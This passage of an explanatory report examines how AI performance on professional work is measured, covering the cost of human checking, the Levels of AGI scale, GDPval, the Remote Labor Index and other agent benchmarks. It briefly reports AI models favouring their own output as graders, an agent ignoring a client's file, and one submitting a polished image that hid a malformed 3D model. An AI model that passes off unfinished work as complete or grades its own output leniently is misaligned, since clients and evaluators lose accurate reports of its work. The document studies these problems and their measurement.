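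Firms can also give AI a task that people do better. Suppose a report has three steps, and AI is good at the first and third but a person is better at the second. If she does the second step, she needs 40 minutes to read the first result, do her own 10-minute part, and check the third. If the AI does all three, she needs only 20 minutes to check the finished report. The firm may accept a somewhat weaker second step to save half her time. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that this can be the cheapest arrangement, and call a run of neighbouring steps done by AI a "chain". In their data, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it. Two jobs with the same share of automatable time could therefore gain quite different amounts from automation, depending on where the automatable steps fall in the workflow.

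New tasks could work in the opposite direction, since people may find new things to do that AI can't. Korinek and Suh argue that new tasks are mostly new combinations of old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI is a recent occupation, but it consists of defining what one wants, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. A system that could do all of those separately should be able to do the job too. Their argument depends on the assumption that all work breaks down into a fixed set of basic operations, but the trouble with long projects may come from how those operations fit together.

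### Checking as the limit

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI gets cheaper, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check what it produces. In their model, each task has two costs. The cost to automate is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so doubling the computing power halves it. The cost to verify is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is good, divided by the expert's experience. That time is milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, but may be years for an investment in a start-up. More experienced experts check faster but also charge more.

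In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI adds to useful output only where automation costs less than the human wage and checking costs less than the task's budget. Because these costs are compared with separate limits, a task could pass both tests and still lose money. If the wage and the budget are both 100 dollars, the AI costs 60 and checking costs 70, the task passes both tests but the firm pays 130. This work fails the break-even rule but would count as worth automating in their model.

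In their view, the danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Competition pushes firms to use AI for them anyway, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm, as with the unchecked 10,000-dollar failure. The gap between the cost of automating and the cost of checking also widens over time. Computing power keeps growing, but AI first takes over the routine work that junior staff need to do to become expert checkers. When experts correct an AI's output, they also produce training data that helps to replace them.

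The argument has several weak points. Catalini and colleagues cite as evidence that people can check the output of the first widely used AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. That fits their theory, but early models could also do these things reasonably well, so ability alone would explain the pattern.

Their result also depends partly on how they define verification. When a check becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automatic test, they reclassify it as execution. Verification is then whatever machines can't yet check, so it will always look like a human bottleneck. Their testable claim is that this remainder is large and shrinks more slowly than AI improves, which they assume in their equations more than they show.

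The formula probably overstates the cost of waiting. It includes the expert's wage for the whole time until the result is known, on the grounds that she is liable until then. But an investor can wait on 20 companies at once, and an insurer can spread the liability over thousands of customers. The hours the expert actually works are a better measure of how many people the checking requires.

People also check one another's work. If a partner in a law firm already spends 30 dollars' worth of time on each junior's memo, the human alternative in the break-even rule costs 130 dollars, not 100. The slow check in the table is then worthwhile, since 85 is less than 80% of 130, or 104. The comparison therefore depends on how much harder an AI's work is to check than a person's. It can be much harder, because experienced staff know what mistakes juniors make, whereas AI can fail on an easy part after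 doing a hard part well. Long work also takes more time to check. The 182-page research paper that a recent model produced for One Useful Thing would take longer to check than a typical paper, however little it cost to write.

Having AI check AI could remove the bottleneck, but Catalini and colleagues object that the two systems may share blind spots. Suppose the first AI makes a serious error in 5% of tasks. If the second misses one in ten of these errors, for reasons unrelated to what caused them, 0.5% of tasks end with an undetected error. If it misses half of them because it makes the same errors itself, the figure is 2.5%. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on the damage the errors cause. Evaluators can measure how well automated judges agree with people.

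The concern about future experts is harder to test now because it depends on what happens to people's training over a decade or more. As a remedy, Catalini and colleagues suggest training people on realistic simulated cases generated by AI. Whether that can replace years of real work probably differs between fields such as accounting and surgery.

The argument therefore applies best to long, unusual projects that have no quick test of success. For routine, high-volume work, a firm can check only a sample, as long as an occasional missed error does little harm. If checking a return costs 80 dollars, checking one in ten costs an average of 8 dollars per return. A firm can't do this with a single six-month project, where the first few decisions may determine whether the rest is useful.

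Evaluators also have to pay for checking when they test a system before release, but they need to check only a sample of its work, so they can spend far more on each case than an employer could. They can therefore judge a tax return reliably, but the outcome of a business strategy or a drug-development plan may take years to appear, however much they spend.

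## What "expert level" means and how it is judged

An evaluator who wants to know whether a system prepares tax returns at expert level has to choose the person to compare it with. Most adults would make a mess of a difficult return, a typical preparer gets ordinary ones right, and a few specialists can handle a company with branches in six countries. Evaluators and forecasters use five reference humans:

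- *An unskilled adult* has no training in the task.
- *The median skilled worker* does the task for a living, and does it better than half of the others who do.
- *The 90th-percentile professional* is better than nine in ten colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this person, as of 2025.
- *The top expert* is the best person alive at the task.
- *A whole profession* has the combined skill of its members. No individual matches it, because the best trial lawyer is not also the best patent lawyer.

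The same score can look good or bad depending on which people it is compared with. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from a company that compares AI models, also lists human results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard academic questions. Experts with PhDs get 65% right, while skilled people without that expertise get 34% even with web access. A system that scored 50% would be far better than the second group and clearly worse than the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median person tested on a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Astra needed fewer actions than that person on 96% of levels. No profession trains people for those puzzles, so the result is weak evidence of how well Astra would do professional work such as accounting.

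### The Levels of AGI scale

Morris and colleagues arrange most of these reference humans into a scale. A second dimension, generality, separates systems built for one kind of task from those that handle a wide range of non-physical work.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
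| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots such as ChatGPT as Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging overall.

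"Expert" has a stricter meaning on this scale than in everyday speech, where any qualified accountant is an expert. METR does not specify which meaning it uses, so its "expert level" could correspond to level 2 or level 3. OpenAI's charter requires only that systems "outperform humans", which Morris and colleagues match to level 4.

The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so Morris and colleagues would measure English writing only against adults who are literate and fluent in English. For professional work, the comparison group is harder to define. If 1,000 people prepare tax returns for money and the best 100 of them hold a certificate, the median certificate holder is at the 50th percentile of certificate holders but the 95th percentile of all preparers. A system that matched her would be rated Competent among certificate holders but Expert among all preparers.

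Users may also get worse results than a system can produce. Morris and colleagues estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 was Expert in principle, because it made better pictures than most people can draw. In practice it may have been only Competent, because most users couldn't write the instructions needed to get its best pictures.

Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark for the scale. They leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. They also leave open whether the people a system is compared with may use tools, including AI.

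### Blind comparison of work samples

A program can mark a test that has right answers, but work such as a patient's care plan or a sales presentation has no single right answer. Evaluators therefore ask people who do that job to compare two versions, one by a professional and one by an AI, without telling them which is which. OpenAI's GDPval uses this method.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, up to five from each of nine sectors. They are the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. That share is based on O\*NET tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in these occupations earn about 3 trillion dollars a year in total, and they include lawyers, registered nurses, film editors, concierges and private detectives.

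Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. OpenAI required at least four years' experience and accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. The writers had 14 years' experience on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a five-member band, with labelled microphones and monitors and numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

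OpenAI's models screened each task for obvious problems. Human reviewers then checked it at least three times, and five times on average. One reviewer had to confirm that another member of the occupation could complete the task with the material provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Half of them take a professional four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and used those tasks for its scores at launch.

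For those scores, each model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's deliverable, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders worked in the relevant occupation, saw the request and the files, and averaged over an hour per comparison. They could prefer either deliverable or call a tie, and they had to justify their choice in writing.

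The headline score counts ties as wins, so an AI that is as good as the professionals scores above 50%. If 14% of comparisons are ties, such an AI wins 43% and loses 43%, so it scores 57%. A score of 50% would mean that the AI was still somewhat behind.

The comparisons were also not perfectly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

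### Scores since launch

When GDPval launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6% wins or ties. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives 83.0% for that model, a figure The Next Web (2026) reported on 5 March. The latest official figure appears to be the 84.9% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April. The same table lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, lists results on dozens of tests, but its tables include no GDPval score.

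| Reported | System | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.5% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 39.0% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Much of this rise is probably real, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and sells most of the models in the table. The 220 requests have been public since September 2025, so later models may have been trained on them. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI has not said how many graders it has used since the original paper. They are also unsure how high the share of outright wins could go, because some professional work may leave little room for improvement. They therefore consider the combined share of wins and ties the most informative score.

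### From a win rate to a percentile

To compare these scores with a 90th-percentile bar, we need to convert win rates into percentiles. The simplest conversion assumes that professionals' work varies in quality, that the AI's work is always equally good, and that graders always recognise the better of two deliverables. The AI then wins whenever the professional's deliverable is worse than its own, so an AI that wins 74% of comparisons is at the 74th percentile. To reach the 90th, it would have to win about 90%.

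GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% includes ties, so the model would be between the 60th and 74th percentiles. Splitting the ties evenly puts it at the 67th. GPT-5.5 would be at the 85th percentile at most.

The conversion fails if the AI's quality varies from task to task. Suppose an AI does better work than every professional on 74% of tasks and worse work than every professional on the rest. Like the steady AI, it wins 74% of comparisons, but it also beats the 90th-percentile professional 74% of the time, which the steady AI never does.

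Less extreme cases need some mathematics. Let the quality of professionals' work follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the AI's work follow another, with an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*. The AI's win rate is then

Φ(m / √(1 + s²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table sets the win rate at 74% and shows what follows for different values of *s*.

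| Spread of the AI's quality (*s*) | Percentile of its average work | How often it beats a steady 90th-percentile professional | How often its work is worse than a steady 10th-percentile professional's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74th | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 76th | 13% | Almost never |
| 1 | 82nd | 36% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 92nd | 53% | 9% |

An erratic AI with a 74% win rate could therefore do better work on average than the 90th-percentile professional and still produce terrible work one time in eleven. The 90% requirement also changes, because an AI whose average matches the 90th-percentile professional wins only 82% of comparisons if its work varies as much as the professionals' does.

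Each professional's work also varies in quality from day to day, so an AI's percentile among deliverables isn't the same as its percentile among professionals. If half the variance in quality comes from differences between people and half from good and bad days, an AI of constant quality that beats 74% of deliverables beats the average work of 82% of professionals.

Grading mistakes pull scores towards 50%. If graders chose the worse deliverable one time in five, an AI at the 90th percentile would win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of its comparisons. Two such graders would agree with each other 68% of the time, close to the 71% that Patwardhan and colleagues measured. That error rate is probably too high for recent comparisons, because even a flawless AI would then win only 80%. But a system that scores 74% could still be well above the 74th percentile. Scores also understate how an AI compares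 with the occupation as a whole if the professionals OpenAI recruited were better than average, which they probably were.

Scores for single occupations are much less certain. An AI with a true win rate of 74% would beat the professional on all five of an occupation's public tasks 22% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% would do so 59% of the time. Five tasks are too few to distinguish the two, yet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires performance at the 90th percentile in every occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that some occupations had low win rates for every model, which an average across 44 occupations hides.

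Testing an AI against the higher reference humans would need a different comparison. An AI whose work is always at the 90th percentile beats one randomly chosen professional 90% of the time. If a client collects work from ten professionals and keeps the best, the AI beats that work only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), because it must beat all ten.

### AI as the judge

Grading 1,980 comparisons at over an hour each takes about a year of one person's working time, so evaluators would like AI to do it. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 and measured how often it agreed with experts. They scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if it preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores.

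The automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Two graders who flipped coins and never declared a tie would agree 50% of the time, so the automated grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. It did worse on the output of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier findings that models favour their own output. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader had no internet access, ran only Python and handled sounds other than speech poorly. They still recommend grading by human experts.

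Artificial Analysis's version, GDPval-AA, compares models with each other instead of with a professional. The models do the public tasks with web access and a command line, and another model judges their outputs in pairs. The judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro when Brand and Burnham reviewed the benchmark. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings.

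In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 1866. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo formula, the 266-point gap means Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with that model. The next two models scored 1857 and 1856, and the margins of error are about 26 points, so the ranking of the top three is uncertain.

These ratings can't show whether any model equals a professional. Adding 500 points to every model would leave all the predictions unchanged, because only the gaps between ratings matter. The table would look the same whether every model were worse than every professional or better. To find how professionals compare with the models, Artificial Analysis would have to enter professionals' deliverables as another competitor.

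Brand and Burnham suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 might have scored above 74% against professionals on OpenAI's test, because it was well ahead of GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA and GPT-5.2 had scored 71% on OpenAI's test. This inference holds only if GDPval-AA's AI judge has roughly the same preferences as human experts.

### Rare but disastrous errors

A win rate counts ruinous advice as one loss, the same as a memo with a dull introduction. But people would not hire a professional who gave a client ruinous advice once a year, even if her work was otherwise slightly better than her colleagues'.

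Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. About 3% were catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud, and about 26% were unfit for use. The most common rating was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of cases, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample is typical, about 2 in 100 of all its deliverables were catastrophic and another 16 were unfit for use.

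In the same paper, the average task costs 361 dollars when a professional does it, and reviewing the AI's version costs 86 dollars. Under the break-even rule for delegation, using the AI therefore saves money once it succeeds more than about 24% of the time, far below the rate that would match professionals. At GPT-5's 39%, a firm would save about 54 dollars per task. But if reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic deliverables, the firm would lose money overall once the average catastrophe cost more than about 30,000 dollars. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophes.

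People make disastrous mistakes too, but the experiment did not rate professionals' work on the same scale, so we can't conclude that GPT-5 was more dangerous than the professionals. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but a test of 220 tasks is too small to demonstrate a low rate. If a system makes a disastrous error in 1% of tasks, there is an 11% chance that none will appear in 220 independent tasks. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is 80%. A system could therefore pass the test without a disastrous error and still be unfit for medical or legal work, where employers would want evidence from thousands of cases.

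### Polish

Graders may also reward work for looking professional. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI has not explained what it does to make graders think like a paying client and not judge by surface features. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. The Decoder (2025) notes that neat formatting can win points even when the content is no better, and that this advantage disappears in plain text. PDFs, spreadsheets and other formatted files make up over 80% of the deliverables.

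One experiment suggests that a model can raise its win rate by improving its presentation, without learning anything new about fields such as law or nursing. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 new instructions, which mostly told it to turn its pages into images and check them for faults. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

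One defense of the graders is that a PDF full of black squares really is worse, and that clients pay for presentation as well as content. According to the reasons graders gave, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not followed the instructions. So polish probably inflates some scores without explaining the whole result.

Scoring content and presentation separately would settle this better. Artificial Analysis does so on AA-Briefcase, its test of long office projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra scored about 90 points higher overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with better analysis but worse presentation. On GDPval-AA, Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol. Weaker presentation could explain the lower score, but so could less thorough work, since Astra took 24 steps per task compared with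 45 for Sol.

### Work that leaves no document

Graders can compare a financial adviser's written plan blind, but not the conversation in which she learns that her clients are about to divorce, although the plan would be useless without it. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or a firm's own software. Its public tasks match 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count, or 14%.

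GDPval also tested a skill that its main tasks leave out, which is working out what the job is. The shortened requests were 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A related objection is that GDPval's tasks are too self-contained compared with whole projects for clients.

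In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, described AI's economic value "as a complement to workers", even though models can do more and more of their tasks. His view is compatible with high scores on tests of separate deliverables, because those tests don't cover the rest of the job. A low score, however, would show that a system is not an expert.

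Newer systems may be better at handling incomplete instructions. OpenAI claims that Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result. Morris and colleagues would include knowing when to ask for help in any test for AGI. Blind comparison of finished files can't measure this skill well, because a file made after the right question may look the same as one made after a lucky guess.

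## Whole projects done for clients

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI systems on whole freelance projects, such as an advertisement made for a client, whereas GDPval uses shorter tasks that professionals wrote up for the test. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI launched the index in October 2025.

### Buying finished work

The collection described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects. To gather 207 of them, the developers posted jobs on Upwork, a freelancing website, and paid an average of 41 dollars for each sample of past work. They received 550 projects from 358 freelancers and discarded those that were incomplete, needed contact with the client or came in formats that judges couldn't open. The remaining projects are mostly digital work that the developers found online and used with the makers' permission.

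Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The work took people a median of 11.5 hours, but a few very long projects raise the average to 28.9 hours. The median cost was 200 dollars, and the projects were worth 143,991 dollars in total.

The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 fields, and the largest include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. The selection is skewed partly because judges had to be able to examine everything in a web browser, which ruled out desktop and back-end software. The developers also excluded work that requires a team or a conversation with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They left out most legal work for privacy reasons, and they dropped content writing and related fields because AI could already do many of those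 projects.

Including the excluded writing projects would raise the score, while including tutoring or project management would probably lower it. An automation rate of 40% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 40% of freelance work.

### The question for the judges

A judge reads the brief, looks through the professional's version and the AI's version, and chooses one of three verdicts:

- The AI's version falls short, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
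- It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
- It does that and is also better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least acceptable in this sense. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides.

Unlike GDPval's graders, these judges know which version the AI made, and they are warned about typical AI faults during training. A judge who distrusts AI could therefore mark its work down. The instructions partly correct for this by telling judges to forgive the AI for any minor omission that the professional also made.

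Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judging was reliable, because almost all the AI work failed in 2025, and two judges who each passed a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. The developers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every AI success and checked a random sample of 50 projects for good work that judges had wrongly rejected. They found none, but a sample of that size can only rule out an error rate above 5.8%. If judges had wrongly rejected 5.8% of the work, a score of 2.5% should have been about 8%.

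It is also unclear what a competent human would score. Another freelancer of equal skill would sometimes produce something worse than the original and so score below 100%, but Scale Labs' official leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has no entry for a second human.

### From 2.5% to 41%

| Reported | System | Automation rate | Projects, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
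| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | About 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The project counts can be calculated from the percentages. The early systems were close, with Manus leading the next two by a single project.

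Sources give two success rates for Fable 5. The leaderboard and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* both give 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%, or 35 successes out of 218, and explains that the developers had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure, 15.8%, lies between 14.6% and 16.1%, so the developers probably finished the evaluation once the model was available again.

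The November scores come from a 10 November ranking reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. It quotes the Center for AI Safety as finding that the top score doubles every three months. The table fits that claim, but the score can double only once more, because a second doubling would take it past 100%. Fable 5.2 also scored far above every other model. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, so most of the rise since July comes from one model.

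As with tasks and hours, a share of projects can differ from the share of work it represents. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating approval processes, gives an example in which people keep only 20% of cases but 40% of the labour. Similarly, when RLI launched, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth only 1,720 dollars, or 1.2% of the total value. The gap may have narrowed since, because newer models do no worse on longer projects than on short ones.

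Scale AI concluded from the first results, in which the top score was 2.5%, that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation. That was a fair reading, but about a year later the top score was more than 16 times higher.

### A ring with a different stone

In one project, the client has an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut centre stone and wants the same ring with a marquise-cut stone, a long oval with pointed ends. The freelancer gets a reference photo and a table of specifications, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

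Scale AI describes an early agent's attempt at what appears to be the same project. The agent ignored the client's file and sent two new AI-generated images. They looked amateurish, and the rings in them didn't match.

By July 2026, Fable 5 had produced a 3D model and pictures of a recognisable ring. The Center for AI Safety considers the ring much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. It says a client would not accept any of the three Fable 5 projects shown in its post, which also include an advertisement for a tree-care company and a redesigned bathroom.

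Early failures were often this obvious. In about 400 evaluations from 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the AI's deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Anyone can see that such a video is wrong, but to see what is wrong with the newer ring, a reviewer has to open the 3D model, rotate it and know what good prongs look like.

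### An AI judge that was too generous

Mazeika and colleagues found that human judges took 11.4 minutes per verdict, so three verdicts on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours for every system tested. The developers therefore built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens and inspects both versions in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

The developers calibrated the automated judge on four older models, adjusting its pass mark until it passed about the same share of their work as human judges had, which was 3.3%. They then applied it to two newer models that were not used in the calibration.

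| System | Human judges | Automated judge | Least number of wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | About 3% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43) | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45) | 25 |

The automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3, so most of its passes for both models were mistakes. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human verdicts did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't measure how much of the work AI can do.

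The problem didn't show up in calibration because only the overall pass rate was matched. A judge that wrongly passes five projects and wrongly rejects five others gets that rate right even if it can't recognise good work. The error became visible when newer models began to produce work that looked finished, because the two kinds of mistake no longer cancelled out.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the files in professional software, use it competently and look for what a client would notice, which is where current agents are weakest. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was untextured and malformed. A judge that looks only at the picture, without opening the model, wrongly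 passes the work.

The difficulty is smaller where the evidence is written records. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare and finance work such as appeal letters and audit papers, also uses a judge that acts in the working environment to verify results. Comparing a letter with a patient's file takes less skill with graphical software than checking the geometry of a building.

The developers asked human judges to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project, which was ample when most of the work had obvious faults. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer and judges to agree less often as AI improved. If the time limit hasn't changed, judges may now be missing subtle faults in some of Fable 5.2's 99 successes.

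### Better testing conditions

Some of the rise in scores may come from changes to the test. In 2025, the agents that the developers ran themselves had a default session limit of one hour. The average attempt cost $2.34, and none cost more than $30. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents also had little relevant software installed and that the available harnesses were poorly suited to the work.

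By July 2026, the developers had changed nearly all of this:

- *Time.* Each project could run for up to 24 hours.
- *Software.* The agents worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications for 3D design, video, audio and documents, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one.
- *Harness.* Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' own coding agents, with an added tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs.
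- *Budget.* The limit was 50 dollars a project, or 150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text.
- *Review.* A separate critic agent examined each version as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.

The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improves results but not by how much, and its post doesn't include an older model's score under the new conditions. Without that score, it's impossible to tell how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better models and how much from better testing.

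Brand and Burnham report that the developers extended the time limit and installed more software before they tested Claude Opus 4.5. It still scored only about 4%, so those changes alone didn't produce high scores. In July, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 ran in the same harness with the same critic, and Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but this mostly offset its higher price, so the gap in scores is probably due to the model. The November scores are harder to interpret because Welingelichte Kringen mentions a 24-hour limit and a budget but not how large the budget was.

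The conditions may still hold the systems back. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents have to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

A given score is also worth less to a business when runs use larger budgets. Under the break-even rule, running Fable 5 on a typical 200-dollar project and checking its work can cost at most 32 dollars in total, because it succeeds 15.8% of the time. Runs that used the whole 150-dollar budget would therefore lose money on average, even if checking were free. At Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate, the limit is 83 dollars. A client who knows which kinds of project usually succeed can do better by delegating only those.

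The developers publish a measure of savings that uses the lower of the human and AI costs for each project and treats a failed AI attempt as infinitely expensive. When the AI fails, the measure therefore counts only the human price and leaves out the money spent on the failed attempt and on checking. This overstates the savings for a client who does not know in advance which attempts will succeed.

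### Cluttered files and checkable outcomes

RLI gives an agent exactly the files it needs, while employees usually have to find the right ones among many. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, tests whether agents can do this. Professionals in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law devised its 480 tasks. Brand and Burnham describe one in which the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law. The file system contains details of the breach and articles on the law, but also files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws outside the EU.

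The tasks take experts about two hours on average. About 90% of the answers are text, and another AI model scores them against a rubric, a list of facts that a correct answer must contain. A rubric is easier to apply consistently than a general impression, but it suits legal and financial questions better than design. Mazeika and colleagues found that design work could satisfy every item on a rubric and still look unprofessional.

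Opus 4.6 had the best score in February 2026, 30%. Brand and Burnham suspect the harness lowered models' scores, because it made them manage 79 tools, many of which only repackage software the models already know how to use. The task writers used AI to make the tasks harder, so a score of 30% doesn't mean a model would fail 70% of ordinary work in these professions. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5's re-release, which had a stricter cybersecurity filter, did worse on software tasks but about the same on professional-services tasks.

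Agents' Last Exam, which the University of California, Berkeley co-leads, uses a program instead of judges to compare each result with a hidden answer. Its 122 public tasks cover 55 sub-industries of non-physical work, according to *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a page from Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. In one task, the agent searches a person's whole genome for variants, and the program counts how many the agent finds and how many it reports wrongly. In another, the agent lays out a circuit board.

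In late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% of tasks completed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro tied for second place with 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%. The top four are within four tasks of each other and ran in different harnesses, so their order means little. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score with partial credit was 77.4%. If completed tasks get full credit, it averaged 58% on the tasks it failed. Partly correct work may be of little use to a client, who still has to find and fix what is wrong.

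The benchmark has 122 tasks across 55 sub-industries, or about two for each. Every task must also have a checkable answer, which limits what the tasks can be. One of the two legal tasks is to compute fees from a billing register. A program can verify that result, but not a lawyer's advice on whether to settle a case. The benchmark therefore measures AI on work that is easy to check, which Catalini and colleagues would expect to be worth automating soonest.

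| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Banking, consulting, corporate law | 55 sub-industries |
| Files supplied | Only what the project needs | Relevant files among irrelevant ones | A prepared environment for each task |
| Scoring | Three people compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI model applies a rubric | A program checks against a hidden answer |
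| Best score | 41.3% (November 2026) | 30% (February 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |

### What a perfect score would show

Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI can automate jobs. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each task is a single fixed request. The AI works alone and submits once, without asking what the client meant or revising after feedback.
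2. Each task is isolated from the rest of a business, including its policies, its strategy and its other work.
3. Real jobs include much of what these tasks leave out, such as finding out what people want, agreeing on a specification and keeping several projects going at once.
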